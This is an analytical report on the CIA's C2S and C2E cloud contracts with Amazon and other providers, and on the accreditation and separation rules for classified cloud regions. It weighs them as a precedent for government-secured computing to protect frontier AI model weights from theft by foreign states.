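# US intelligence community cloud contracts as a precedent for state-secured AI computing

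## Classified computing, commercial clouds and the question for frontier AI

Since 2014 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has run data centers that hold Top Secret information for American intelligence agencies. The work began under a 2013 contract with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) called Commercial Cloud Services (C2S). Amazon owns and maintains the machines, the government decides whether they are secure enough, and the agencies pay for what they use. In 2020 the CIA awarded a larger successor contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), under which five commercial cloud providers compete for orders: AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM.

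A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. Foreign intelligence services have good reasons to steal these models. Commercial companies already run computing for intelligence agencies behind a government security boundary. Could an AI developer train or keep its models behind one too, and still sell them to the public? This would require state-secured compute, meaning AI computing facilities whose security a government sets, supplies or enforces to resist other states. The intelligence contracts are the closest thing to a working example.

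### An analyst rents a server

An analyst who wants to search a large set of satellite images may need a server for an afternoon. If the images were public, she could use a public cloud, whose provider owns the data centers and rents capacity in them over the internet to any paying customer. She would pick a machine from a menu, and the provider's control plane would find room on a physical computer and start her server. The control plane is the software and accounts through which the provider creates, changes and monitors everything in the cloud. Another customer on the same computer may be a shop or a bank. AWS says its customers can start hundreds or thousands of servers in minutes, rather than planning hardware purchases weeks or months ahead.

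She also picks a region, which is a group of data centers that the provider runs as one unit, with its own copy of the provider's services. AWS divides each region into Availability Zones in separate buildings, so that a fire or flood in one leaves the others working. Customers choose a region based on delay, cost and the legal requirements for their data, according to *Expanding the Cloud* (2011) on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer. AWS then had five general-purpose regions, in the United States, Ireland, Singapore and Tokyo. It had just added another region, GovCloud, because federal rules reserve certain defense-related data for "U.S. persons", broadly citizens and permanent residents. AWS (2011) promised that nobody else would have physical or network access to GovCloud.

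The analyst's real images are classified, so she cannot use GovCloud for them either. She works in the intelligence community, the group of federal organizations that collect and analyze intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the community, which had 17 members when C2S began and now has 18. The German broadcaster DW lists three main levels of American classified information: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A presidential order defines them by the harm a leak could do to national security, which is "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Some intelligence, often about particular sources or methods of collection, is also designated Sensitive Compartmented Information. Officials divide this information into compartments and grant people access to each one separately.

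The analyst needs a security clearance to see any of this. The government grants one when it formally finds, after a background investigation, that she is eligible for information up to a given level. Even then, she may see only what her job requires. She handles compartmented material in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that the government has approved and that is protected against intruders and eavesdropping. Companies new to defense work often have no SCIF. AWS describes a partnership that lends them one, with an approved connection to its Top Secret cloud, and claims that this cuts the wait from years to weeks.

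From inside the SCIF, the analyst rents her server in a classified region, which an official has authorized to hold Secret or Top Secret information and which ordinary customers cannot use. She picks a machine and pays for the time, much as she would in a commercial region. AWS advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud, and a support staff of cleared US citizens. The isolation includes an air gap, meaning that the region has no ordinary network connection to the internet or to less trusted networks. The analyst can still reach her server because AWS sells dedicated private lines between its Top Secret cloud and suitable customer sites. New software also has to get in by some controlled route.

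Before a system can hold classified information, an official must accredit it by formally deciding that its remaining security risk is acceptable for that class of information. An attacker may still get into an accredited system. The Top Secret regions are accredited under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which sets the community's rules for that decision, and a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, rates clouds on its own scale, where Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers information up to Secret. The department uses Impact Level 7 for networks with more restricted data.

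Now suppose the analyst wants an AI model on her server to describe what the images show. The model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In training, the developer sets these numbers by feeding the model enormous amounts of text or images and adjusting the weights repeatedly, using thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Serving is running the trained model to answer requests. The analyst needs only serving, which Microsoft offered the agencies in May 2024 when it put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reports that the model was static. It could read the files that users gave it but could not learn from them, which kept secrets out of the weights. Microsoft spent 18 months on the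 project, which included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the model, but the intelligence community had not yet tested and accredited it when it went live.

### From GovCloud to frontier models

AWS opened its first Top Secret region in 2014, before the lower-level Secret region in 2017, according to its *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*. A second Top Secret region followed in 2021, over 1,000 miles from the first by AWS's account, and AWS (2025) announced the opening of the second Secret region on October 22, 2025. Most of the public detail about the contracts comes from the trade press, chiefly Nextgov's *Daring Deal* on C2S and *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract* (2020) on C2E, because the CIA has not published the C2E documents.

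Frontier models came to classified computing last. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed Microsoft's GPT-4 system, and AWS News Feed (2025), a third-party digest of AWS announcements, records it in the AWS Top Secret cloud in January 2025. By June of that year, agencies at the highest level of national security were using a special family of Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). The broadest step is the set of agreements described in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* and dated to May 1, 2026 in Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The department's release and the letter both name eight companies, while The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) leaves out Oracle.

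| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | AWS launches GovCloud, a region for sensitive government work that only US persons can enter | AWS |
| Early 2013 | The CIA awards C2S to AWS, worth up to $600 million over up to ten years | Nextgov |
| 2014 | AWS launches its first Top Secret region | AWS |
| 2017 | AWS launches its first Secret region | AWS |
| November 2020 | The CIA awards C2E to five companies | Nextgov |
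| 2021 | AWS announces its second Top Secret region | AWS |
| May 2024 | Microsoft deploys a GPT-4-based model on an air-gapped cloud | Manson |
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes available in the AWS Top Secret cloud | AWS News Feed |
| October 2025 | AWS opens its second Secret region | AWS |
| May 2026 | The Defense Department announces agreements to put eight companies' AI on IL6 and IL7 networks | War Department |

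Until recently the tenants of these regions were mostly agencies, so the analogy with a private AI developer was loose. It became closer with a new service, which Intelligence Community News' *AWS launches Secret Cloud for Industry* dates to June 30, 2026. The service lets cleared defense contractors and research institutions run their own classified work in an AWS Secret region. Previously, they needed their own secure server rooms. Amazon names the arms maker Northrop Grumman as the first user and says a new classified environment takes days to set up, whereas buying hardware and fitting out a building typically took months. In a summit talk quoted by MeriTalk, an AWS executive said the contractors use the same Secret regions as the Department of War.

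So a private company can already keep its own sensitive work inside a government-accredited commercial cloud. But that work is still classified, and the contractor does it under the National Industrial Security Program, the federal system for supervising companies that hold government secrets. The contractor service has no provision for a commercial product such as a model that anyone can use for a monthly fee. The same limit applies to a project closer to AI. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defense contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers for intelligence and defense agencies.

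### Why a state would steal model weights

Training a frontier model takes a very large budget, scarce chips and skilled people, but the finished model can fit on a portable drive. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte. A state that got hold of the file would save the cost of training and could use the model for hacking, intelligence analysis or weapons research. It could also retrain the model to remove its developer's safeguards, or search it for weaknesses to use against everyone who relies on it. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this to someone who has the weights, and it cannot recall them.

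Public cases show that people try to obtain AI companies' secrets, often from the inside. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes two from 2026. In January a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room; Mint reports no link to a foreign state. Neither account mentions stolen model weights, the theft that worries people most, so the cases are better evidence of motive and insider risk than of weight theft.

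Government-grade security is attractive for AI because governments have tools against such attacks that companies mostly lack: background investigations, counterintelligence services, approved buildings, closed networks and secret intelligence on what other states are attempting. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not as a business decision for the companies. The research institute RAND has defined five levels of protection for model weights, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. But government ownership does not guarantee that a system is secure. Anonymous sources in The Standard's *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026) said that hackers had broken into the platform, which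 four commercial providers supply, and one source said that the intruders had reached its control plane.

### Five tests of the precedent

The intelligence contracts are a good precedent for frontier AI if the two cases share the features that made the contracts work. The most important features to compare are the assets, the attackers, the patterns of work, the scale and the incentives.

A classified region holds the files of many agencies, so a thief who gets one analyst's images still misses nearly everything else, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights once has the whole model. Existing arrangements also mainly protect the customer's data. Microsoft kept its model static so that secret questions could not leak out through it, and AWS promises agencies that model providers will not receive their content. These protections may also secure the weights inside the classified region,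 but the developer's commercial data centers usually hold copies of the same or closely related weights, and a thief would target those instead.

Classified computing and frontier AI seem most alike in the attackers they face. Foreign intelligence services want the secrets of both, and people with legitimate access can take them. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took files from the National Security Agency that officials said he should not have been able to reach. The Google engineer was also an insider.

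Patterns of work are harder to match. An intelligence analyst loads images, runs a search and passes the result to other cleared people, all inside the secure boundary. Serving a commercial model means continuously answering requests from unvetted customers over the open internet. Training is easier to isolate because it has no outside users, but researchers change their code constantly and bring in outside software and data, and every item would have to cross the boundary.

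The contracts' dollar values give a rough measure of their scale. C2S was worth at most $600 million over ten years, an average of $60 million a year. C2E runs for 15 years and has no published ceiling, but Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) quotes the figure "tens of billions" from the procurement papers. Even $20 billion would average about $1.3 billion a year, divided among five companies and every kind of computing service. The contracts are a fair guide for AI only if security arrangements of that size can be extended to cover a frontier training cluster and the staff who run it.

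Incentives may be the most awkward of the five. The CIA went to Amazon for modern computing, not security. The intelligence agencies already had guards, clearances and closed networks. A former intelligence official told Government Executive, in the account that Nextgov carries, that the agencies wanted speed and "needed to buy innovation", with cost a lesser concern. In return for accepting restrictions, Amazon got a paying customer. A frontier developer already has modern computing but is short of security. If it moved behind the boundary, its research would slow and it would have a smaller pool of people to hire from. Unless the government paid for that or required the same of competitors, the developer would bear those burdens alone.

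## The 2013 contract for a copy of Amazon's public cloud

In June 2012 the CIA invited cloud companies to bid for C2S. The winner would install a copy of its existing public cloud on government premises, modified where necessary, and operate the copy for the intelligence agencies, according to *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) issued that decision after IBM lost the contract and complained. The dispute then went to the Court of Federal Claims, where Judge Thomas Wheeler described the job as building a "custom clone" of the provider's public cloud in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013).

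The CIA does not normally disclose its contracts. In a June 2014 letter (Meeks, 2014), it agreed to process a Wall Street Journal request for this one but warned that a backlog would delay its answer. The two rulings are still the best public evidence of the contract's terms.

### A public cloud on private premises

The CIA could have built its own cloud, like the one the National Security Agency (NSA) launched in 2013. An agency that builds its own cloud chooses the design, buys the machines and organizes every upgrade. This gives it full control, but it gets only the improvements that its own staff and contractors make.

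The CIA had also used ordinary private clouds, which serve a single organization. FCW's *Sources* (2013), which first revealed the Amazon deal, described them as small and highly specific. C2S differed because 17 agencies were to share it, and it would run copies of the services that AWS sold to Netflix and Airbnb. Journalists still often called it a private cloud, and outsiders could not use it.

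AWS already rented GovCloud to federal agencies, but it ran in Amazon's buildings. *Amazon shifted strategy in pursuit of CIA contract* (Greene, 2013) reported that the CIA would be the first AWS customer to have the servers on its own premises. This was awkward for Amazon, which had been telling the market that standard services from a provider's data centers were the better way to buy computing. According to an Amazon court filing that Greene cites, the CIA had called what it wanted a "public cloud". Nextgov's *CIA's Amazon-Built Cloud Goes Live* (2014) called the CIA's system a public cloud "built on private premises".

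Amazon's engineers maintained the hardware as they did in the company's public data centers. Accounts agree that Amazon's machines stood on a government site, but differ slightly about the building. Greene describes a data center owned by the agency, whereas AIwire's *Spy Agency Adding Capabilities to its AWS Cloud* (2015) reports that the CIA's chief information officer, Doug Wolfe, said the government had provided only concrete pads and power.

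The agencies could buy two kinds of service. Under infrastructure as a service, AWS managed the networks, storage, servers and the virtualization software that lets several users share one physical machine. The agency managed everything that ran on top, starting with the operating system. Under platform as a service, AWS also managed the operating system and supporting programs, leaving the agency responsible only for its applications and data. Much of that extra software came from other companies or open-source projects, which later caused trouble.

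### Why the CIA bought instead of building

The intelligence agencies' leaders argued in 2011 over whether to build a cloud or buy one. They could have afforded to build one. The agencies' spending on information technology reached $8 billion in 2013, according to budget documents that Edward Snowden leaked, and Nextgov judged that they could have spent billions on their own cloud without much protest from Congress. But a former intelligence official said that anybody could build a data center, and described the aim as buying innovation. The agencies hoped to catch up with the pace of new commercial products.

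They also expected to store a great deal of data. Gus Hunt, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said the agency tried to collect everything and keep it forever because a piece of information may become valuable only when something else arrives later to connect it with (quoted in FCW's *CIA commits to the cloud*, 2016).

The CIA's choice of bidder supports the former official's view that cost mattered less than speed and innovation, though cost did play a part because the community's technology strategy aimed to reduce spending. The agency picked Amazon over IBM even though Amazon's evaluated price was $54 million, or 58 percent, higher. The official who made the choice wrote that the difference, spread over five years, did not outweigh Amazon's technical strengths. She recorded this before the dispute began, so it is better evidence of the agency's priorities than interviews given afterwards.

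AWS made more than 200 improvements to its public cloud in 2013. According to Nextgov, the intelligence community could adopt such improvements "as it sees fit", so the copy would not change automatically with the original. AIwire (2014) reports that before the launch Wolfe had already named products he wanted, including Kinesis, which handles continuous streams of data, and Redshift, which analyzes large stores of it. In its *IC C2E Market Survey* (2019), the CIA proposed that the successor contract require priority services within 90 days of their commercial release.

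Amazon's engineers improved the public cloud under commercial conditions outside the secure boundary, and the agencies then brought those improvements inside. If a frontier AI developer moved its research inside such a boundary, its new models would have to move in the opposite direction, out to paying customers. C2S is therefore a much better precedent for bringing a finished commercial product into a secure facility than for inventing one there.

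### What the $600 million covered

The C2S contract set general terms and fixed prices in advance, and the government then made specific purchases under it, called task orders. In the first task order, the government paid a fixed price for the program management needed to bring the cloud into operation. In the second, it bought cloud services for the first year of operation. Each bidder also supplied a catalog with a fixed price for every service, and the agencies could order more services from it.

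GAO lists a period of 270 days to reach initial operation, a base ordering period of four years, and options to extend by three years and then two. Wheeler instead describes an initial ordering period of five years, followed by the same two options, for a possible total of ten years. Neither ruling explains the difference. The simplest explanation is that Wheeler counted the 270-day construction period as part of the first five years. Adding 270 days to GAO's four years gives about four years and nine months, and GAO also mentions a price comparison "over 5 years".

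According to GAO, C2S had a maximum value of $600 million "over the base period", which was the first four years. FCW's *IBM steps back from CIA deal* (2013) also gives four years. The usual account spreads the same sum over ten years. FCW's unnamed sources gave that version in March 2013, *CIA's Amazon Private Cloud Now Online* (Sverdlik, 2014) called C2S a "10-year $600 million contract", and both Nextgov and FCW repeated the ten years. GAO's version deserves more weight than the anonymous one because GAO had the CIA's documents and held a hearing with its officials. Wheeler does not give the ceiling.

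By GAO's description, the contract could average as much as $150 million a year rather than $60 million, or about $127 million with the construction period included. GAO gives no ceiling for the option years. It was describing the contract the CIA put out to bid, and the signed version could have differed.

The $600 million was the most that the agencies could order, and they were free to order far less. Both rulings came before the cloud opened, so they cannot show how much the agencies went on to spend.

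The construction deadline is hard to check for a similar reason, as the public documents do not say when the 270 days began. The CIA and AWS signed the contract on February 14, 2013, but the dispute with IBM lasted until October. The cloud came online around the start of August 2014, about 300 days after the court allowed the work to go ahead. That would be a month late if the 270 days began with the court's ruling. Wolfe counted from the award and said that AWS had been up and running in less than 18 months. He announced "final operational capability" in February 2015.

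### How Amazon beat a cheaper bid

A bidder first had to show that it was an established commercial cloud provider with a large public service. AT&T and Microsoft protested parts of this requirement, and the CIA removed the wording they had challenged. It later narrowed the field to Amazon, IBM and a third company that neither ruling names.

The CIA then judged the technical and management proposals, past performance, security and price. Price counted for slightly less than the other factors combined. To compare prices, officials wrote six sample scenarios, and the bidders priced each one from their catalogs. The evaluated price was the total for these scenarios and the first task order, after the CIA corrected for differences in how the bidders read the instructions. Wheeler published the figures, including several that GAO had blacked out.

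| Criterion | IBM | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Price after the CIA's corrections (evaluated price) | $93.9 million | $148.06 million |
| Price as the company proposed it | $64.8 million | $149.06 million |
| Guaranteed minimum | $39 million | $25 million |
| Overall risk | High | Low |
| Security | Pass | Pass |
| Live demonstration of the technology | Marginal | Very good |
| Written technical proposal | Very good | Exceptional |
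| Promised service levels | Satisfactory | Very good |
| Management | Very good | Satisfactory |
| Confidence from past performance | Moderate | High |

IBM got its "marginal" rating over auto-scaling, which adds computing power to an application when demand rises and removes it when demand falls. Without auto-scaling, an agency has to estimate its peak demand and reserve enough machines in advance. IBM promised auto-scaling for every application in the intelligence cloud. But the CIA was buying a copy of a public cloud, so it examined IBM's existing one and gave limited credit for promises about the copy. It marked IBM down because the company's final proposal cast doubt on whether its public cloud could auto-scale applications that customers brought themselves. GAO found the criticism reasonable.

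IBM argued that the same reasoning should count against Amazon, whose public cloud had five outages between April and December 2012. CIA officials knew about the outages from the news, but decided that the reports lacked the detail needed to lower Amazon's rating. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an Amazon customer, told the CIA that its critical services had never gone down, because it had arranged for other machines to take over. GAO sided with the CIA on this point too.

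The CIA graded security only as pass or fail, and Amazon and IBM both passed. A bidder would have gained nothing by exceeding the security requirements. The competition is therefore poor evidence that Amazon's cloud was safer than IBM's, let alone safer than the CIA's own data centers. A senior CIA official told Nextgov that Amazon's cloud would be at least as safe as those data centers, but the official represented the buyer and spoke before the cloud had opened.

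The detailed security work came after the award. In the summer of 2014 the CIA was still testing the cloud against its requirements, and Wolfe told an AWS event that there had been "some interesting conversations and debates on security". Every intelligence agency could take part in the accreditation. The CIA paid Amazon extra for better computing and relied on the government's own process to decide whether the result was secure enough. Amazon had not competed on security, which might be an AI developer's main reason for wanting such a facility.

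### Paying a provider that has to build first

AWS had to fill the CIA's site with equipment before any agency could pay to use it. In a public cloud, a server that one customer doesn't need can go to another, but only 17 intelligence agencies could use the servers at the CIA's site. If those agencies were slow to move their work there, the servers would sit idle at Amazon's expense.

The guaranteed minimum limited this risk. Each bidder named a sum that the government would have to pay for the first year of service, however little the agencies ordered. Amazon named $25 million, so if the agencies had ordered only $10 million of services that year, the government would have owed another $15 million. GAO explains that the CIA wanted to let bidders recover part of their initial spending on infrastructure.

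A high minimum moves the risk back to the government. IBM asked for a minimum of $39 million, roughly twice what the CIA expected to buy from it in the first year, so the agency would probably have paid for services it did not use. IBM also wanted the right to ask for new terms after the second year if that year's orders did not exceed the minimum. Wheeler observed that this would have let IBM win with a low price and argue for a higher one later. CIA officials believed the two conditions made IBM's price advantage smaller than it looked.

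Amazon's $25 million was about 17 percent of its evaluated price for five years. The fixed price of the first task order added to this, but neither ruling gives that amount or the cost of construction. Amazon appears to have carried most of the risk that the agencies would not use the cloud. In February 2015 Wolfe admitted that adoption and usage were "behind where we hoped to be", partly because of lingering worries about security. Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to ‘phenomenal partnership’* reports that La'Naia Jones, a later CIA chief information officer, said in 2024 that "the risk was on AWS". She was speaking at an AWS conference and could be expected to praise the company, but the terms of the contract support her claim.

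Amazon had reasons to accept this besides the agencies' orders. Analysts put the annual revenue of AWS at roughly $3 billion in 2013, so even $150 million a year would have added only about 5 percent. Some corporate buyers still dismissed AWS as technology from an online bookseller, and James Staten of the research firm Forrester told Greene that the CIA contract was "a lighthouse win" because it would show other customers that the service was safe. A frontier AI developer might value such a signal less, and a guaranteed minimum would have to be far larger to be significant relative to the cost of a frontier training cluster.

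### IBM's protest

IBM complained to GAO on February 26, 2013, twelve days after the award. GAO rejected most of its arguments but accepted two, one about a clause on malicious software and the other about a price scenario for analyzing 100 terabytes of data. IBM had priced a single 36-hour run, while the other bidders had assumed that the machines would operate all year. The CIA scaled IBM's price up to 243 runs, enough to fill a year. GAO objected that the CIA did not know how many runs Amazon's price covered, so it could not tell whether the two prices were for the same amount of work.

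GAO recommended that the CIA reopen the competition, and the CIA agreed. Amazon then sued to stop the new competition, protesting in its complaint that IBM could revise its bid "now that it has AWS's price and ratings in hand" (Greene, 2013, *Amazon.com lawsuit criticizes handling of CIA contract*).

Wheeler ruled for Amazon on October 7. He wrote that the competition "was not even close" and that IBM had no chance of winning, whatever mistakes the CIA had made. He also accused IBM of deliberately changing its price for the data scenario to have grounds for a protest if it lost. IBM strongly denied this. It asked for a halt to the work while it considered an appeal, but withdrew the request after the government argued that further delay would harm national security.

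### Who answers for code that Amazon did not write

The clause on malicious software matters more for the precedent than the rest of the dispute. The original clause required the contractor to certify that it would "undertake to ensure" that any software it provided was free from computer viruses that could damage systems or reveal data to unauthorized people. The contractor also had to tell the CIA's contracting officer immediately about any problem with malicious code.

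After the CIA had chosen Amazon, the company asked for a change to the requirement during the final negotiations. In a memorandum dated February 12, 2013, two days before the signing, the CIA agreed to apply the requirement only to software that Amazon itself had developed and provided. It therefore did not cover Red Hat Enterprise Linux, an operating system, or MySQL, a database program, which were outside open-source products that Amazon planned to supply. It also did not cover the security tools that Amazon offered from other companies.

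The CIA agreed to the change without understanding it. Its officials admitted to GAO that they thought Amazon was still certifying all the software. The contracting officer testified that he would have objected if the agency had examined the change more closely.

The CIA defended the change by pointing to other parts of the contract. AWS still had to meet the intelligence community's accreditation rules, which include protection against malicious code, and its detailed plan for doing so was part of the contract. The agency acknowledged that these provisions did not replace the certification or the duty to report malicious code immediately. It thought Amazon's signature on the contract satisfied the certification requirement. GAO saw no reason to consider the loss of the reporting duty immaterial, and concluded that the CIA had materially relaxed a requirement for Amazon alone.

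Wheeler agreed with the CIA that the clause was redundant and noted that the agency had since dropped it for that reason. He also noted that IBM had no grounds to complain. IBM had asked for similar protection in its own bid, offering no warranties for software made by third parties, so the change could not have been the reason IBM lost the contract.

The two rulings mostly concern different questions. GAO considered whether the CIA had changed the terms for one bidder, while the court mainly considered whether the change had harmed IBM. They conflict on redundancy, where GAO has the better argument because Wheeler does not discuss the lost reporting duty. But even the original clause offered modest protection, because it was a promise to make an effort and covered deliberately harmful code but not the ordinary programming mistakes that also let intruders in.

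Amazon therefore took responsibility for finding malicious code under its security plan, but would not guarantee that software written by others was free of it. IBM's bid suggests that this was a normal commercial position. A public cloud contains so much outside software that a provider could hardly promise that all of it is clean, and a copy of the cloud contains the same software. Responsibility for the remaining risk fell to the government officials who accredited the cloud. If a hidden flaw in outside software got through, the agencies would lose secrets and have no claim against Amazon under the narrowed clause.

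The amount of outside software soon grew. In 2015 Wolfe announced that a product from the data company Cloudera would run on the CIA's cloud, and the agency was preparing a classified version of the AWS marketplace, where customers can get programs from many suppliers. John Edwards, Wolfe's successor as chief information officer, said of the marketplace that "things that used to take us months take us minutes," according to OODA Loop. Checks at the boundary matter more when software comes in faster. A frontier AI developer would bring in large amounts of open-source code for training its models, and under the C2S terms the cloud provider would not vouch for any of it.

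## What separates a classified region from the commercial cloud

The CIA asked for a copy of Amazon's public cloud, including third-party software, so a classified region has much in common with the commercial cloud. Similarly, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which approves clouds for the Defense Department, says in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) that a provider's Secret cloud should be "an exact or close copy" of its commercial offering. But the provider must dedicate the machines to federal customers and keep them separate from everything else it runs.

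DISA's rules are detailed but cover systems only up to the Secret level. The main public rule for Top Secret regions is Intelligence Community Directive 503, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its current text, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, covers how agencies should judge risk but does not prescribe a design. Most other public information about Top Secret regions comes from the companies that sell them.

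### The layers of separation

The outermost layer of separation is the building. At lower levels, DISA does not consider the room when it judges separation, but Secret data must be in a facility that the government has approved for classified material. The facility can be on a military base or belong to the provider. Cleaners and repair workers need a background investigation or an escort. These rules hinder burglars and anyone who wants to attach a device to a server. DISA allows the cloud to share space in a building, as long as the provider's staff meet the entry requirements for that space.

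A Secret cloud is less isolated than the term "air gap" implies. It is a closed part of SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information, but its traffic can cross a commercial carrier's lines if the government encrypts it with algorithms meant for national security systems. DISA also provides for "executive travel kits", which let users reach SIPRNet over the internet through approved gateways. A Secret region's isolation therefore depends partly on encryption. It keeps out people who search the internet for a way in, and someone who taps the carrier's cable gets only encrypted data. The public rules do not show whether Top Secret networks allow similar exceptions, and the description of isolation as "complete" in Amazon's Top Secret cloud comes from the company itself.

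Everyone at the provider with access to a Secret cloud's systems must be a US citizen with at least a Secret clearance. Staff whose misconduct could do government-wide damage need a deeper background check, called a Tier 5 investigation, and the provider must have at least five employees who have passed one. DISA explains that cloud staff usually have no permission to see customers' data but could get at it through their work. Microsoft claims in *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* that its Secret cloud meets the citizenship and clearance rules.

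Screening makes it harder for a foreign intelligence service to place an agent among the region's staff, but it does much less to stop a cleared employee who changes sides later. The citizenship and clearance rules apply only to people with access to the region, so a programmer who works only on the commercial cloud's code may not need a clearance.

The provider also needs separate accounts and a separate control plane. Administrators of a Secret cloud log in with a government hardware token, and their tools run on SIPRNet as well. A password stolen from a commercial administrator therefore doesn't work inside the Secret region. However, if the region is a close copy of the commercial cloud, its control plane probably runs much of the same code. An attacker can rent a commercial account, look for flaws and expect some of them to exist in the classified region too, but would still need access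 to that region to exploit them.

Encryption protects stored data from the provider itself, and DISA wants the department to have exclusive control of its keys. An employee who steals an encrypted disk cannot read it. An agency that leaves the cloud can destroy its keys, making the remaining data unreadable without needing the provider's help. The agency can keep its keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that it alone manages, or use the provider's key service if the NSA has approved it. The NSA's evaluation takes at least three months and may rely on the provider's own statements where the NSA cannot test directly. But a server normally has to decrypt data to work on it, so an intruder who controls the running server may still be able to read it. DISA claims only that encryption increases the work an insider or hacker has to do.

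Once delivered, a classified region's hardware is kept separate from the commercial cloud's. In a commercial cloud, an attacker can rent space on a shared computer and try to break out of their own virtual machine into another customer's. In a Secret cloud, they would first have to get in through a federal customer, because the machines serve nobody else. Agencies can share machines with one another, though, and DISA accepts separation by software between them. Before delivery, the servers presumably come from the same designers and factories as the provider's commercial ones. Someone who tampers with a chip at the factory does not have to break into the region, because the provider will install the chip there. ODNI tells agencies to treat supply-chain risk as part of security risk, but this instruction alone does not show how well anyone checks the servers.

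Software is the layer least separated from the commercial cloud, because the contracts are meant to bring in commercial code. The provider and the government can decide what to admit and when, but uncleared commercial engineers and outside suppliers may have written most of that code.

The last layer is legal authority. DISA requires data to stay under exclusive American jurisdiction, normally inside the country or its outlying areas, so that a foreign government cannot seize it. Separate machines also protect an agency's files from American police, who could take them while seizing the files of a company under investigation if both were on the same disk. Because the provider is a private company that can be sold, it must warn the Defense Department six months before a change of ownership, which gives agencies time to retrieve their data.

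In the table, "government rule" means DISA's published requirements for Secret clouds. For Top Secret regions, the same entries are based mostly on inference or the provider's own statements.

| Layer | What is separate | What the region still shares | Attacker it hinders | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Approved facility with controlled entry | Possibly a building with other tenants | Burglars, people who plant devices | Government rule |
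| Networks | Closed network without ordinary internet access | Carriers' cables, for encrypted traffic | Remote hackers | Government rule; provider's word for Top Secret |
| Staff | Cleared US citizens | The employer and its senior managers | Foreign agents who apply for jobs | Government rule; provider's word that it complies |
| Accounts and control plane | Logins, tools and management network | Much of the program code | Thieves with commercial passwords | Government rule; shared code is an inference |
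| Encryption keys | Keys under the agency's control | The provider's machines, which process the decrypted data | Provider's employees, disk thieves | Government rule |
| Hardware supply | Machines for federal customers only | Designers and factories | Hostile customers on the same machine | Government rule; shared factories are an inference |
| Software supply | Checks and timing of updates | Most of the code | Authors of known malware | "Close copy" rule; the checks are not public |
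| Legal authority | Exclusive US jurisdiction | The company's owners | Foreign courts and governments | Government rule |

The most useful gaps for a state trying to steal data are in the factory, the software supply chain and the cleared workforce. The other layers mainly stop outside attackers who have no help.

### Who accepts the risk

An official must decide whether these layers are good enough for a particular system. ODNI has called this decision an "authorization" instead of an "accreditation" since a 2015 amendment, according to Microsoft's *Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503*. AWS still advertises its regions as "accredited."

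Under Directive 503, the head of each intelligence agency names an authorizing official, normally its chief information officer. The official must be a government employee, so a cloud provider cannot accept the risk on the government's behalf. The official appoints a security assessor, who examines how people manage and operate the system as well as its technology. ODNI does not let the assessor make the final decision, presumably so that the person who finds the problems has no stake in overlooking them.

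The authorizing official then weighs the assessor's findings against the agency's mission, budget, schedule and counterintelligence concerns. The official can let the system operate, let it operate under conditions, or refuse, and must give reasons in writing. A deputy can make this decision unless a breach of the system could do severe or catastrophic harm. If the official accepts equipment or software that still poses a high or critical risk in such a system, the intelligence community's chief information officer must be told.

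When many agencies use the same cloud, they need a way to avoid each repeating the assessment. For services designated as common to the whole intelligence community, the community's chief information officer makes the decision or delegates it to the agency that runs the service. Joint teams can do the testing. Other agencies should then accept the assessment as far as practical and test only what differs in their own setup. This saves work, but a mistake in the assessment can affect every agency that relies on it. In ODNI's words, a risk that one agency accepts is "effectively accepted by all IC elements".

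The decision is not permanent. Agencies must monitor their systems continuously and can reassess them. The directive itself sets no waiting period for updates and leaves the detailed standards to the community's chief information officer.

At IL6, the level for Secret defense systems, the cloud needs one authorization and each system that an agency builds on it needs another. A provider first needs a sponsor within the Defense Department. If it will host the cloud in its own building, it also needs a contract that involves classified work, because the government will not otherwise clear the building. DISA acknowledges that this is circular, since a company without a cleared facility cannot get IL6 authorization before it wins a contract.

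A federally accredited private firm then tests the cloud, unless it is on a military site, where the department's own assessors do the testing. DISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles clearances for the building and staff, review the firm's report together. DISA's authorizing official can then accept part of the risk by granting a provisional authorization, which covers one service and not the whole company. Before any Secret data goes in, an official at the agency that wants to use the cloud must also accept the risk to that agency's information.

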